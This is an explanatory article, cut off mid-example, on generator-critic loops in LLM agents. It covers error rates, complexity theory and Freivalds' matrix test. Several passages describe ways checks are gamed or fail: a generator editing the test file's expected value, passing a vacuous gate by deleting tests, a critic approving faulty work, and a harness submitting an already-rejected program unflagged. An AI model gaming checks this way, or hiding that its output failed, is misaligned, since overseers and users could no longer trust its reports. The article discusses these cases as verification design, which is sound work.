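# Generator-critic splits in LLM agents: when external checks make verification more reliable than generation

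## What is a generator-critic split, and what counts as an external check?

In a generator-critic split, one component of an AI agent proposes an answer and another decides whether it is good enough. The generator is a large language model (LLM), which produces text, including program code and plans, in response to a prompt. The critic can be another LLM, the same LLM with different instructions, or an ordinary program such as a test runner. The harness is the conventional software that calls the models, runs their tools, passes messages and enforces the rules of the loop between generator and critic. Developers use the split mostly for writing software, but also for planning, spreadsheets, research reports and question answering.

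The design is based on the expectation that judging an answer is easier, or at least more reliable, than producing one. Whether that holds depends on the mistakes the critic makes and on what it can see or run. This is why there is interest in external checks, whose verdicts are based on something outside the model's own judgement, such as the output from running a program or a record the critic looked up. The literature has no settled vocabulary, and "verifier", "validator", "evaluator", "judge" and "gate" can all mean some kind of critic.

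### The loop, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list. That request is the task. The specification is the statement of what a right answer must satisfy. It might be a sentence (return the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has even length), or a few example lists with the expected results. The generator then proposes something:

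```
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and takes the middle element. It correctly returns 2 for [3, 1, 2], but for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of the median, 2.5.

If the critic then runs the function on both lists, it finds that the second result is wrong and rejects the proposal. It may return only "fail", or it may also give feedback that lists the input, the value returned and the value expected. The harness can then ask for another attempt or give up. If the function had passed, the harness would have accepted it and stopped. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) defines an agent loop this way, as a bounded sequence of model, validator and feedback that repeats until the validator passes the answer or the budget of model calls runs out.

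### Three kinds of critic

The simplest critic is a program, such as a compiler, a test suite or a linter (which scans code for known faults). A test suite calls the function on [1, 2, 3, 4], gets 3 instead of the expected 2.5, and reports a failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such deterministic checks wherever they exist, because the generator can't change the result by arguing eloquently.

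A model with tools has more freedom, because it chooses what to test. The critic in *VeriHarness* (2026) can trace a claim in a report to its source, recompute a quantity or execute code. A library of written "skills" directs it to things worth checking, such as whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. A critic like this might test the median function on a list of even length although nobody had specified that case, but it might also miss it.

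A model that only reads has just the task and the answer to work from. To catch the fault, it must trace the code in words: there are four elements, four divided by two is two, and position two counting from zero is the third element, so the function returns 3. In *QualityFlow*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a critic that works this way and called the method Imagined Execution. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, about 98% of the programs it accepted were right. The team did not run the tests on MBPP because the tests visible in the problem also decide the grade, so running them would have leaked the answer. On HumanEval, a similar benchmark, the whole system scored about as well with imagined test runs as with real ones. Short functions are probably easier to check this way, though, since there are only a few lines to trace.

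The test runner's verdict is an external check and the reader's is not, even when the reader is usually right. A model with tools is harder to classify. The tool's output comes from outside the model, but the model decides what to run and what the result means, so the verdict still depends on its judgement. For example, an engineer at Anthropic gave a critic a browser to click through the applications a generator had built. In early runs the critic found genuine faults, decided they weren't serious, and approved the work anyway.

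### Another attempt: resampling or revision

After a rejection, the harness can resample, drawing fresh answers to the same prompt until the critic accepts one. Nothing carries over from the failure, so each new median function is as likely as the last to mishandle lists of even length. The harness can instead run a revision loop, in which the generator uses the critic's findings to change its last answer. If the critic rejects a correct function by mistake, resampling leads to one more draw, while a revision loop may lead the generator to change code that had nothing wrong with it.

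Two papers from March 2023 are the usual reference points for revision loops. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but barely changed on mathematics problems (from 92.9 to 93.1% for GPT-4) because the model could not identify which solutions were wrong. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics grew to more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among an actor, an evaluator and a third component that turns a failure into written advice for the next attempt. For programming tasks, the evaluator ran up to six unit tests (small programs that call a function and compare its result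 with an expected value), which the model had written itself. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80 to 91% on HumanEval and fell from 80 to 77% on MBPP. On fifty hard Rust problems, the full loop solved 68%, a single attempt 60%, and a loop without tests 52%. Without tests, the agent could not recognize when a program was already right, so it kept making harmful edits.

The gain from a revision loop also depends on the feedback the critic gives. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific comments with generic ones, the score on a task of reversing a text's sentiment dropped from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no comments it was zero. The effect on a code-optimisation task was far smaller, with scores of 27.5 for specific comments, 26.0 for generic ones and 24.8 for none. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* used text-based games to compare a raw error message with feedback that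 gave the location of the fault, the observed value and the allowed alternatives. With the same amount of compute, the fuller feedback worked much better.

### Binding verdicts and advice

A rejection has no effect unless some part of the system acts on it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) observes that in the dominant agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent's own output reports that it has finished. The paper's alternative has a worker, a declared budget, and a gate that the worker cannot write to. The last condition matters because a generator that can edit the test file can change the expected value for [1, 2, 3, 4] from 2.5 to 3, and the incorrect median function then passes.

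Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, make the same distinction between a binding verdict, which ordinary program logic enforces, and advice that the generator may ignore. They add that the number of rejections must be limited, and that a system which reaches the limit should decline to answer and name the check that failed. In their pilot study, a small model attempted five questions twice, each requiring four linked look-ups. Without checks, the agent completed none of its ten runs because it kept calling tools until it reached a step limit or the provider's token limit. With deterministic checks, it answered eight correctly and declined two. This evidence is thin because the second pass reproduced the first exactly, so the real count is four questions out of five. Afoud and Wu also concede that a rule against repeating the same action could have prevented the endless runs by itself, without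 any test of correctness.

Some systems submit an answer even when every candidate has failed the check. In *QualityFlow*, if all the later programs fail, the harness submits the generator's original program, which the critic had already rejected. That may be sensible on a benchmark, where a blank answer scores zero, but a user who receives the program can't tell that it failed.

Google's coding agent Jules, a public product, included a critic that checked patches by reading them. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe how the critic read each finished patch and its description in a single pass, without tools, and flagged problems without fixing them. Jules then revised the patch, and the critic could read it again, until it had nothing left to flag. One of their examples is a patch that passes all its tests but fails on unseen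 inputs, the same problem as with the median function. Every change had to go through review, but they do not say whether Jules could finish while the critic still objected. In January 2026 Google added a critic that reviewed plans before any code ran. Google reported in *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) that this reduced task failures by 9.5%, but did not explain how it counted failures. On 29 October 2026 Google announced that it was phasing Jules out and moving its capabilities into Antigravity, its platform for agent-based development, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). Other reviewers remain in use, including Sashiko, an open-source system that Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, present as a tool to help Linux maintainers catch bugs.

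### Soundness, completeness and error rates

A check is sound if it never accepts an answer that violates its specification, and complete if it never rejects an answer that satisfies it. Either property is easy to get alone. A check that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. (The words also describe whole systems: in LLM-Modulo, a planning design that pairs a model with external critics, soundness comes from the critics and completeness from the generator's range of candidates, as *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains.)

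Most checks are neither, and then the question is how often they err in each direction. Suppose a generator writes 100 median functions, of which 60 are right, and a critic judges them all:

| | Right answers (60) | Wrong answers (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 54 | 8 |
| Critic rejects | 6 | 32 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that the critic accepts, 54 of 60 or 90%. The false rejection rate is the remaining 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts, 8 of 40 or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, 54 of 62 or about 87%. A sound check would accept no wrong answers, so the 8 in the table would be 0, and a complete check would reject no right answers, so the 6 would be 0.

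Precision depends on the generator as well as the critic. If only 10 of the 100 functions had been right, a critic with the same two error rates would have accepted 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and precision would have fallen to about 33%.

Papers do not always distinguish these quantities. Shinn and colleagues report a "false positive" rate of 16.3% for the self-written tests on MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval, but they define it as the probability that a program is wrong given that it passed. This is one minus precision, so despite its name it cannot be compared directly with another study's false acceptance rate.

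To measure the two error rates, researchers need answers they already know to be right or wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write checking programs, runs each program on a hidden set of right and wrong candidates and records which ones it accepts. Which error is more common can depend on who wrote the check. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, *Veritas* (2026) found that checks written by an agent mainly erred by rejecting right solutions, while the benchmark's official checks more often accepted wrong ones.

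A measured false acceptance rate also depends on which wrong answers are in the sample. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran their repaired gates on 209 deliberately damaged files, and the gates accepted none. When they froze the gates and tested them on new kinds of damage, the false acceptance rate was 23.3%.

A harness can combine critics by accepting an answer only when a program and a model both accept it. The program must then have accepted any wrong answer that gets through, so adding the model can add false rejections but cannot raise false acceptances above the program's own level, as Bhardwaj and colleagues prove. This guarantee needs no measurement and holds however many wrong answers the model accepts.

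All of these definitions depend on the specification, so a sound check can still accept an answer that isn't what the user meant. Suppose the specification for the median function consists of three example lists, with lengths three, five and seven. A test runner is a sound and complete check for that specification because it accepts exactly the functions that return the listed values. The faulty function returns all three, so the runner accepts it even though the runner is working correctly. Afoud and Wu make the general point that a deterministic gate passes anything wrong in a way its predicate does not express. The advice to prefer deterministic checks is therefore useful against persuasion but offers little help with coverage.

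A check can also have a more basic flaw than a missing case. If it reports success whenever no test fails, it will report success when there are no tests, so a generator can pass by deleting the test file. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this vacuity, and found 47 gates with the defect in their own code, which had passed review and shipped. The fix is to require that the thing under test exists.

Missing cases have no such general remedy. Before each stage of work, Anthropic's engineer had the generator and the critic agree in writing on what "done" would mean, and one stage of one project had 27 criteria. Bugs still remained in deeply nested features that the critic had not tested thoroughly. For the median function, adding a list of four numbers as an example covers the missing case, but only if whoever writes the specification thinks of lists with even length.

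## Why can checking an answer be easier than producing one?

The usual argument that checking is easier comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. For some problems, the difference can be calculated precisely. The argument applies only if the checker follows a procedure that takes little computation, and a language model that gives its opinion of an answer may not.

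### Graph colouring and the class NP

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The three-colouring problem is to give each vertex one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Scheduling exams into three time slots has this form, with exams as vertices, edges between exams that share a student, and time slots as colours.

To check a proposed graph colouring, a program goes through the edges once and compares the colours at the two ends of each. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, wrote their checker as a single loop in Python. A graph with 100 vertices has at most 4,950 edges, so the loop makes at most that many comparisons. A solver that tries every three-colour assignment may have to test $3^{100}$ of them, about 5 followed by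 47 zeros, and each extra vertex triples the number.

Three-colouring belongs to the class NP. Whenever the answer to a problem in NP is yes, there is a short piece of evidence (a certificate) that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Three-colouring is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which dates from 1971 and was still open in late November 2026, according to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026). Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

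Good solvers are far faster than trying every possibility. *An $O(n^{0.1537})$-Coloring Algorithm for 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) gives the best running time for exact three-colouring as roughly $1.3289^n$ for $n$ vertices, which is about two trillion for 100 vertices. Later the same month, OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions with at most three variables each, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Since a three-colouring problem can be translated into 3-SAT with three variables per vertex, the result applies to colouring too. *Faster Exact Algorithms for 3- and 4-Coloring* (2026) cites a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time is $2^{o(n)}$, which grows more slowly than any exponential. The running time can't be polynomial,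 because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would have settled P versus NP. The known gap between finding and checking an answer has therefore narrowed, and nobody has proved that a gap must exist.

For someone building an agent, the methods available today matter more than the conjecture. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the formal statement of P = NP from the practical idea that whatever is efficient to verify is efficient to compute. It suggests that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof of P = NP might not supply a method fast enough to use. The theory also concerns worst cases. Many real graphs are easy to colour, and for those, checking a colouring instead of finding one saves much less work.

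### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Checking an answer can take less computation than producing it even when producing it is fairly easy. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, because each of the million entries in the product needs a thousand. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a proposed product without computing it.

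Suppose the generator proposes that $AB = C$. The critic picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones, computes $Br$, multiplies the result by $A$, and compares this with $Cr$. If $AB = C$, the two columns agree for every $r$. Multiplying an $n \times n$ matrix by a column takes $n^2$ multiplications, and the critic does this three times per round. With $n = 1{,}000$, a round takes 3 million multiplications and ten rounds take 30 million, or 3% of the 1 billion needed to compute $AB$ by the schoolbook method.

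A single round of checking can miss an error. Let $A$ have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let $B$ have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the generator writes 51 instead of 50. If the critic draws $r = (1, 0)$, both sides equal (19, 43) and it misses the error. If it draws $r = (0, 1)$, one side is (22, 50) and the other is (22, 51), so it rejects the product. Of the four possible columns, the critic catches the error with (0, 1) and (1, 1) and misses it with (0, 0) and (1, 0).

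For any matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, at most half of the possible columns $r$ fail to reveal an error. If the product is wrong, $D = AB - C$ has at least one nonzero entry, say $d_{ij}$. Row $i$ of $Dr$ is $d_{ij} r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. If $r_j$ switches from 0 to 1 while the other entries of $r$ stay fixed, the value of the row changes by $d_{ij}$, so it can't be zero both times. The possible columns therefore fall into pairs, and at least one column in each pair reveals the error. With ten independent draws, a wrong product passes every check with probability at most $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1024.

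The true acceptance rate is therefore 100% and the false acceptance rate is below 0.1%, so the test is complete and very nearly sound. The bound applies to every wrong product, including one designed to pass, whereas a false acceptance rate measured on a sample of wrong answers has no such guarantee. The bound depends on the critic choosing the columns at random, so the generator must not have access to them in advance. If the critic always drew (1, 0), a generator with that information could put anything in the second column of the product and still pass. The guarantee also requires exact arithmetic, since rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when the product is right.

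Ten rounds of checking the product of two $n \times n$ matrices take $30n^2$ multiplications, while recomputing it by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$. Checking therefore takes fewer multiplications only for matrices larger than 30 by 30.

### Conditions for a cheap check

Both examples have an explicit specification. A graph colouring must have no edge with the same colour at both ends, and a matrix product $C$ must equal $AB$. These specifications leave nothing to interpret and, unlike the example lists for the median function, cover every case.

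The proposal must also include the evidence needed to check it. A critic can inspect a proposed colouring, but if it receives only the answer "yes, three colours are enough", it has to solve the problem itself. The harness designer can often choose to ask for this evidence. A generator that reports a bug can include an input that triggers it, and one that answers from documents can include the passage it relied on. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly treats a worked solution as a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. The generator has to find the whole chain, while the critic only has to check that it is valid.

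The last condition is that the check doesn't have to repeat the search. A critic that checks a sum by adding the numbers again may catch a slip, but it does as much work as the generator. The obvious way to check a matrix product is to recompute it, but Freivalds found a way to check it without doing so.

Formal proofs satisfy all of these conditions. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The proof was found with the company's model Claude. As Maier describes, it arrived as a finished archive in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so others could check the whole proof. The check did not depend on how the proof was found.

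### Claims without a cheap check

The advantage disappears for many claims that something does not exist. The generator can show that a graph has a three-colouring by presenting one, but to show that it has none, the generator must somehow rule out every colouring. Sometimes it is enough to point to four vertices that are all connected to each other, because they need four colours. But a ring of five vertices that all connect to a central one also needs four colours, and it contains no such group. No known kind of short evidence works for every graph without a three-colouring, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

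Agents often claim that something doesn't exist, for example that no other file uses a function or that no published study contradicts a finding. A log of the agent's searches helps, but the critic still has to either judge whether the search was thorough or repeat it.

An answer is optimal only if no better one exists. It is easy to check that a 12-slot timetable works, but not that 11 slots would be too few. Stechly and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by computing the smallest possible number of colours for each graph beforehand and including it in the problem. The checker then only had to examine the colouring.

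Checking whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent poses a more fundamental difficulty, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs always give the same output. Given any program $P$, we can write a function that takes a number $k$, runs $P$ for $k$ steps, and returns 1 if $P$ has finished and 0 if it hasn't. This function returns 0 for every $k$ if and only if $P$ runs forever. An equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes by comparing this function with one that always returns 0, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. An agent that rewrites old code to make it faster is claiming that the two versions are equivalent. Testing can refute that claim by finding one input on which they differ, but agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't establish it.

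A formal proof can supply the missing evidence for some of these claims. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim of non-existence, since it states that a certain function has no zeros of a particular kind outside one line. The formal statement must still be checked to make sure it is the intended one. Maier describes a public project in which 117 AI agents worked on P versus NP and every proof had to pass Lean's checks. Lean could guarantee that each statement was true, but another agent judged whether the statement matched its plain-language description. After about twenty hours, Lean had accepted 457 lemmas (small intermediate results), but the count did not show whether any of them brought the answer closer.

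A vague goal such as "make this report clearer" includes nothing definite to check. A developer can turn part of the goal into criteria, such as a maximum sentence length, but a program can then test only those criteria. Writing the criteria is also generation rather than judgement, as *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) observes, so a model can leave some out.

### Why a model's judgement may not get the benefit

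The complexity argument shows that an efficient algorithm for checking a colouring exists, but a language model may not carry it out. The Python loop has to compare the colours on every edge, whereas a model that reads the same colouring can write "valid" after comparing every edge, most of them or none.

Stechly and colleagues object that, to the extent that a model works by approximate retrieval, producing something similar to text from its training, the formal complexity of a task should be largely irrelevant to how well the model does it. In their experiments, GPT-4 judged colourings poorly. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* argues the opposite, based on how models generate text. A model producing a solution must stay consistent over many steps, which is hard when it writes one piece at a time, whereas a critic can examine the complete solution. The paper offers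 this as theoretical intuition, and it holds only if the critic does check the steps.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the model follows the procedure. A model with tools can avoid the problem by writing the loop and running it. Finding out whether a model that only reads follows the procedure requires an experiment.

### Filtering a model's own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the accuracy gained when a critic filters a generator's answers:

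$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of the generator $f$. The critic $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, the rule $w$ determines which scores are high enough, and the first term is the average accuracy of the answers that remain. For a critic that accepts or rejects answers to one question, the gap is precision minus the generator's accuracy. Of the 100 median functions in the example, 60% were right before the check, and 87% of the accepted ones were right, so the gap is 27 percentage points.

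A generator already at 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, however good the critic. The team therefore also defined a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. In the median example, the gain is 27 points out of a possible 40, or 68%.

They measured both with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The judging methods included the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score or verdict with written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers. On mathematics problems, the smallest models mostly gained nothing from filtering. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, while the absolute gap showed no such trend.

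Sudoku should have been the ideal case. The team used 288 puzzles on a four-by-four grid, where checking a solution means confirming that each of 12 groups (four rows, four columns and four blocks) contains four different numbers. These are the results for the Qwen-2 models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
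| 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 |
| 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on Sudoku but did not help the others, although it improved many of the smaller models' answers to mathematics problems. Song and colleagues suggest, as an explanation formed after seeing the results, that the models had seen many examples of mathematics being checked in training but few of Sudoku being checked. This supports the objection that a checking procedure that takes little computation is no use to a model that can't carry it out. These models are old and fairly weak, so we can infer little about current ones from the size at which the gap appeared.

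The gap was also close to zero on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, staying below one point for every Qwen-2 model even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. The team's explanation is that a model either learned the fact or didn't, and rereading its answer gives it no new information. Training a model repeatedly on its own filtered answers also stopped helping. On mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

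### When the gap opens and closes for facts

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue that the gap between producing an answer and checking one covers at least three things: a computational gap, as in graph colouring; an aesthetic gap, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it; and a factual gap, the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. To measure the factual gap, they compare how often a model correctly answers questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with how well it judges proposed answers. They score its judgement by averaging the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects.

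The team controlled what the models had seen by inventing 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them during training. Every model learned to judge an answer before it learned to produce it. The gap between the two abilities then usually closed as both improved, though one of the smallest models kept it throughout. The training loss, the standard measure of progress during training, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

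Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts, but their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off. When the researchers instead retrained the models with a new answer to each question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A critic trained this way would accept an outdated answer, which is a practical problem because new information rarely comes with an explicit statement that the old information is wrong.

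The same stages appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when the team asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor judge answers about poorly covered events. With more coverage, they judged answers better than they produced them, and with the most coverage they did both well. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change its accuracy at either task.

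Those percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting what guessing would achieve, which reduces the average of 84% to 34 points. The difficulty of checking also depends on which wrong answers are used. They note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

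They explain the missing gap on Natural Questions as the final stage, in which a model has seen the facts often enough to produce and judge them equally well. That explanation seems incomplete for models that got most of the questions wrong, since some of those facts may have been too rare for the model to produce or judge. The two studies also used different wrong answers. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, presumably the wrong answers it finds most plausible, while the newer study used wrong answers from outside the model.

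### The Generative AI Paradox

The best-known contrary evidence is in *The Generative AI Paradox*, where West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue that models can produce work they don't understand. They hypothesize that if a model and a person are equally good at producing answers, the person will do better on tests of understanding, such as choosing the right answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 outperformed people at producing answers but did worse at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven of the 10.

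This is a weaker claim than saying that models judge worse than they generate. In the image experiments, the models were more accurate at choosing than at generating. West and colleagues still count this as support, because people chose better than the models and, they assume, would produce worse images. In another test, GPT-4 often answered questions about its own text incorrectly. People did better on the same text, but the researchers assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing and did not test it. Davidson and colleagues treat the paradox as a finding about a different class of task from the one they studied, and leave open why the gap should point in opposite directions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites a more direct reversal, a study in which language models were better at writing test assertions than at classifying which assertions were correct.

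A critic's accuracy can depend on how subtle the wrong answers are. On XSUM, a set of news summaries, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were about something else. When the alternatives were wrong in subtle ways, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people stayed consistently accurate. A generator's mistakes are more likely to be subtle than off-topic, particularly if the generator is good. When Song and colleagues paired the same critic with stronger generators, filtering improved accuracy less, which they attribute to errors that are harder to detect.

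## What does the loop converge on when the check makes mistakes?

A critic that accepts some wrong answers will keep accepting some however many times the loop runs, so its error rates limit the loop's accuracy. One short calculation gives the limit for resampling, and another gives it for revision loops. Both treat the error rates as fixed, which is only roughly true of real systems.

### Resampling until the critic accepts

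Suppose a generator answers a task correctly with probability $p$, and the critic accepts a right answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. With $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the probability that an answer is right and accepted is $pt = 0.27$, and the probability that it is wrong and accepted is $(1-p)f = 0.07$. The critic rejects the answer with probability 0.66, and the harness then draws another.

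Let $s = pt + (1-p)f$ be the probability that the critic accepts any one attempt. For the loop to end with a right answer at attempt $k$, the critic must reject $k-1$ answers and then accept a right one. Adding this up over every $k$ gives the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-s)^{k-1}\,pt = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

In the example this is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. The average number of attempts is $1/s$, or 2.9. Other values give quite different results:

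| Generator accuracy $p$ | True acceptance rate $t$ | False acceptance rate $f$ | Precision | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 90% | 1% | 97.5% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 7.1 |
| 30% | 45% | 10% | 66% | 4.9 |
| 30% | 45% | 0% | 100% | 7.4 |

As with the median functions, precision falls sharply when the generator is weaker, here from 79% to 32%. False rejections also lower precision unless the check is sound, in which case they only add attempts.

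More attempts do not raise these limits. Because each draw is independent, an answer the critic accepts on the tenth attempt is as likely to be right as one it accepts on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general version of the formula that also covers a fixed budget. With at most $N$ attempts, the chance of ending with a right answer is the precision multiplied by $1-(1-s)^N$. In the example, this chance is 57% after three attempts and 78% after ten. The chance that at least one of ten answers is right is 97%, so with ten attempts the loop mostly fails by choosing a wrong answer when a right one was available.

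When an agent gets only one attempt, a check can reduce the number of tasks it solves. Iyengar found that a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues in a single attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The figure fell to 25.1% when a model critic filtered the patches, because the critic rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

Real critics differ widely in both error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such measurements, reports an LLM critic with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. It also reports a specialised scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If we treat the LLM's figures as false acceptance and false rejection rates, a generator with 30% accuracy would reach 52% precision with the LLM and 93% with the scoring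 model, but would need an average of 5.1 attempts with the scoring model instead of 2.1. The comparison probably favours the scoring model because it was tested on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than a generator's own mistakes.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as precision minus the generator's accuracy, which for one task is the same as Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap. In terms of the error rates, it equals

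$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The gain is positive whenever the critic accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In the example, it is 49 percentage points. With the same critic, the gain peaks at 50 points when the generator's accuracy is 25%.

To test whether the formula predicts how real loops perform, Lu and colleagues paired each of 12 models as generator with each of the 12 as critic. The harness drew up to ten answers per problem and kept the last one if the critic accepted none. Verifier gain correlated with the measured improvement, and more strongly at ten attempts than at three, as expected because the formula describes the limit of many attempts. A developer can therefore use one round of checking to estimate the loop's gain without running the loop. The measured gains also depended on whether the generator and critic came from the same model family.

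The limit applies to a critic that only accepts or rejects. If the critic gives scores, the harness can draw a fixed number of answers and submit the one with the highest score. The limit is then the precision among top-scoring answers, which can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted answers. Iyengar compared the two methods on public data. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, choosing the answer that a combination of critics scored highest was right 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a model critic.

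### What a second check adds

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$, which is 9 in the example. The odds start at 3 to 7 and become 27 to 7, or 79%. If the harness also requires a second check with the same error rates but independent errors, the odds become 243 to 7, or 97%, while the average number of attempts rises only from 2.9 to 4.0. If the two checks make identical errors, the second accepts everything the first accepted, and precision stays at 79%.

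Model critics are often closer to the identical case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The models made many of the same mistakes, so their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was right for 90.9% of them, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree about many of these items too, so the figures may not carry over to code or arithmetic.

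A majority vote can lower precision, because it can accept wrong answers that a single critic would sometimes have caught. In an example from Iyengar, the generator is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough to pass any one call to a critic with probability 0.75, and the rest pass with probability 0.05. The critic always accepts the same 90% of right answers, so voting doesn't change how many of those are accepted. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but the majority of a very large number of calls accepts nearly all the plausible ones, or 60%, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. In general, voting lowers precision if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

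Majority voting among critics helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen model critic accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, so the ratio $t/f$ fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models in the pool. On GPQA, where the critics shared fewer mistakes, voting reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised the average precision limit from 57% to 64%.

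### Why averages over tasks mislead

The formula applies to a single task. Using it with averages over tasks of mixed difficulty usually makes the loop look better than it is. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives parameters that show the problem, based on Llama 3.1 8B solving short Python tasks. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones.

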